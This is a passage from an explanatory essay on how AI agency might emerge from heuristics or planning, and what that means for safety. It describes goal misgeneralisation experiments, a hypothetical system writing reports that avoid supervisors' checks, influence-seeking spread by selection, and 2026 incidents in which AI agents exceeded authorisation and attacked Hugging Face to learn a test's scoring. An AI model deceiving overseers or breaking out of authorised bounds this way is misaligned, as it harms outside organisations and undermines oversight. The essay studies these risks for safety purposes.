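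Langosco and colleagues also trained an agent to find a yellow line in a maze. When they then gave it a choice between a red line and a yellow gem, it went to the gem in 89% of 102 trials. This resembles the red-door example that Hubinger and colleagues had imagined. However, Langosco and colleagues say that goal misgeneralisation can occur without mesa-optimisation and that their experiments don't address whether their agents were mesa-optimisers. DeepMind (2022) describes an even simpler case, in which an agent that had to visit coloured spheres in the right order learned to follow another agent that already knew the order. Following requires no plan, and the agent would visit the spheres in the wrong order if the one it followed did.

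These failures did no harm, and some were very limited. A planner with the goal of moving further right would presumably look for a way past the wall instead of jumping against it forever. *Is there a ML agent that abandons it's utility function out-of-distribution* quotes a more general reason to expect limits from Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher. He argues that gradient descent can make a part of a network intelligent only if training exercises that part. A harmful failure would therefore have to use abilities that the system practised in training, in conditions where those abilities do damage. The CoinRun agent had practised running and jumping, so it could run and jump towards the wrong place. By this reasoning, a system made of heuristics is dangerous mainly where it has had relevant practice. This is more reassuring for a video game agent than for one that has practised programming,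 research and negotiation.

### Gradual emergence and its dangers

People who expect agency to build up from heuristics often think this would make it safer. Weak agents can do only limited damage, so their failures would serve as warnings while developers still had time to respond. Unlike Ruthenis, Shah doesn't expect the kinds of problems to change much when a system becomes general, so he thinks lessons from earlier systems will remain useful.

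The CoinRun experiments partly support this. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in 2% of the training levels, the agent became much better at pursuing it. But in another experiment, they trained an agent to find cheese in the upper right corner of a maze, then let the cheese appear in a larger and larger region around that corner. The agent kept relying on location until the region was quite large. In both experiments, the researchers also knew which misleading clue to remove. Developers who don't know what a model has learned in place of the intended goal cannot easily design training to correct it.

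Gradual change can also make it hard to know when to stop releasing new models. Suppose each model is 20% more likely than the last to cause a serious accident. No single release looks much worse than the one before it, but after 20 releases the risk is about 38 times as high. A developer could instead compare every model with a limit fixed in advance. But on the many-heuristics view, no change inside the network marks a particular level of risk, so the limit would be somewhat arbitrary, and a developer under commercial pressure might be tempted to raise it.

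A system made of many heuristics may also have no single goal to inspect. Langosco and colleagues trained the CoinRun agent with a common method in which one component chooses actions and another, called the critic, estimates how good each situation is. The critic gave the highest value to standing next to the wall at the end of the level. But when the researchers made the wall permeable, the agent went straight through it in all 114 cases where it got there. The two components had learned different substitutes for the coin, so anyone who inferred the agent's goal from the critic would have expected it to stop at the wall.

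Shah argued that people don't seem to have a single objective either. Someone might want a family and later decide that public service would be more fulfilling. Another participant asked how anyone could trust a system like that to keep following norms, since a person who isn't very strategic can read something on the internet and decide to become strategic. Shah replied that such systems might well be more dangerous than the mesa-optimisers in the 2019 paper, or safer, and that he was only trying to predict what training would produce.

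Rules can also conflict in situations that training never covered. An assistant might have learned to finish whatever it starts and to leave other people's files alone. The two rules might not conflict for years, until a task required changing someone else's file. The assistant's behaviour would then depend on which rule was stronger. A system with 1,000 rules has 499,500 pairs of rules, and testers can't check them all in every kind of situation. Such conflicts could cause erratic failures, like the industrial accidents that Hägele and colleagues predict, but they could also cause consistent ones if the same rule is always stronger.

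### Influence, deception and groups

Christiano has also described how harmful behaviour could spread by selection. Training and deployment both favour systems that perform well. A system that seeks influence has a reason to perform well, because people give good performers more work and authority. Selection would therefore not remove such systems, and might favour them.

Christiano's account concerns systems that understand their situation, but selection could also spread a simple habit without any system planning it. Suppose 1% of the AI systems in use tend to make themselves seem indispensable, and people therefore copy them 10% more often than the others in each round of development. They would make up half of all systems after about 48 rounds and 99% after 100. This result depends on the 10% advantage, which developers could reverse if they noticed the habit and penalised it. The penalty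 would be less effective against versions of the habit that are hard to notice, so those versions would have an advantage over the obvious ones.

Nate Soares argues that deception could arise from general skills that are harmless in themselves. For example, a system might learn to get around obstacles, predict how people will react and choose which facts to include in a report. Each skill is useful in ordinary work. But if its supervisors' checks keep delaying a project, the system might treat the checks as another obstacle and write a report that avoids triggering them. Training could have penalised every obvious lie without removing any of the three skills.

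This makes Christiano's point about practice less reassuring. Training would have exercised every skill involved, but not in that combination. The system would still have to combine them, and the argument is strongest if it has a general planner that does so readily. But a system of heuristics that can combine its rules at all might occasionally produce the same result, and training would then reinforce the combination if it improved the score.

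Nenad Tomašev and colleagues proposed in 2025 that general capability could also emerge when many AI systems with different skills cooperate, before any one of them is generally capable. One system might be good at research, another at programming and a third at dealing with people. Safety-testing each system alone would not show what the three can do together, so Tomašev and colleagues want developers and regulators to oversee the interactions between systems as well.

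This is the many-heuristics view on a larger scale. Herbert collected cans although none of its behaviours represented the whole task, and here the parts would be entire AI systems. One reader of Barnett's post gave the example of ants, which search effectively as a colony whether or not any individual ant does. The same behaviour sometimes leads them into a death spiral, in which they follow one another in a circle. Someone who studied a single ant would probably predict neither the search nor the spiral. People can record the messages that AI systems in a group exchange, which is an advantage for safety. Those records would help less if the systems coordinated through their effects on a shared environment, as Herbert's behaviours did.

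### How beliefs about intelligence affect judgements of risk

*Realist and Pluralist Conceptions of Intelligence and Their Implications on AI Research* (Oldenburg, Dhar and Søgaard, 2025) traces much of the disagreement about AI risk to beliefs about what intelligence is. Realists think it is a single capacity that systems have to different degrees. Pluralists think that there are many kinds of intelligence, each tied to a context, and that no common scale can measure them all. For example, a desert ant finds its way home by tracking the distance and direction it has travelled, which works well in a featureless landscape but would work poorly in a forest.

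According to Oldenburg and colleagues, realists worry most about a superintelligent system that pursues its goals in every domain, and look for alignment methods that work everywhere. Pluralists give more weight to existing harms in particular areas, such as bias in criminal justice, misinformation and job losses, and want separate safety measures for each. Realists also tend to prefer regulating systems by their general capabilities, while pluralists tend to prefer regulating them by their uses. Oldenburg and colleagues cite the EU's AI Act as an example of regulation by use, though the Act also has special rules for the most capable general-purpose models.

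This explains why people can look at the same test results and disagree about what to fear. But realists also disagree with each other about safety work. Oldenburg and colleagues say that realists who want weaker systems to help align stronger ones assume that both run the same underlying process. Ruthenis, a very strong realist, rejects such plans because he thinks the weaker systems would lack that process. Pluralists can consistently worry about future harms as well as present ones, since a system with many unrelated skills, some of them superhuman, could do enormous damage. Oldenburg and colleagues acknowledge that many researchers take both kinds of risk seriously.

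### The incidents of 2026

In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed several incidents in which their AI agents exceeded their authorisation and, in some cases, broke into outside organisations' systems. In August METR, which evaluates AI systems, published an investigation of the most serious incident. METR found that about 700 of some 1,200 OpenAI agents had taken part in an attack on the company Hugging Face during a security test, and that they seemed to be mainly trying to understand how the test was scored.

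Someone who expects a single general algorithm could see this as planning. The agents went past barriers that should have stopped them and kept working towards an outcome, in a situation their training probably did not cover in detail. One would also expect a planner that aims at a high score to take an interest in the scoring. On this reading, the incidents are early signs of a mechanism that will become more effective as it controls more of the system's behaviour.

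Someone who expects many heuristics could point out that training on scored tasks rewards persistence and attention to how the scoring works. These habits would usually be useful, but here they may have been stronger than the habit of staying within bounds. A single fixed aim also doesn't obviously explain why about 500 agents stayed out of the attack, although those agents may have had different information or tasks. Those who share Tomašev and colleagues' concern would focus on the cooperation between the agents, which testing one agent at a time could not have revealed.

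Researchers could try to tell whether the agents were planning or acting from habit by repeating such a test in a sealed simulation and telling them at the start exactly how it is scored. If the agents had exceeded their authorisation only to learn the scoring, a planner would no longer have a reason to do so, but a habit of pushing past any barrier would probably persist. The result would help developers decide what to correct, though it would not be conclusive, because a planner might want something else behind the barrier.

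The incidents also give mixed support to the hope that early failures will lead to correction. OpenAI announced in August that it had paused some of its training for two weeks, so a failure short of catastrophe made a developer more cautious. But OpenAI reported another incident in September, which suggests it had not yet fixed the underlying problem.
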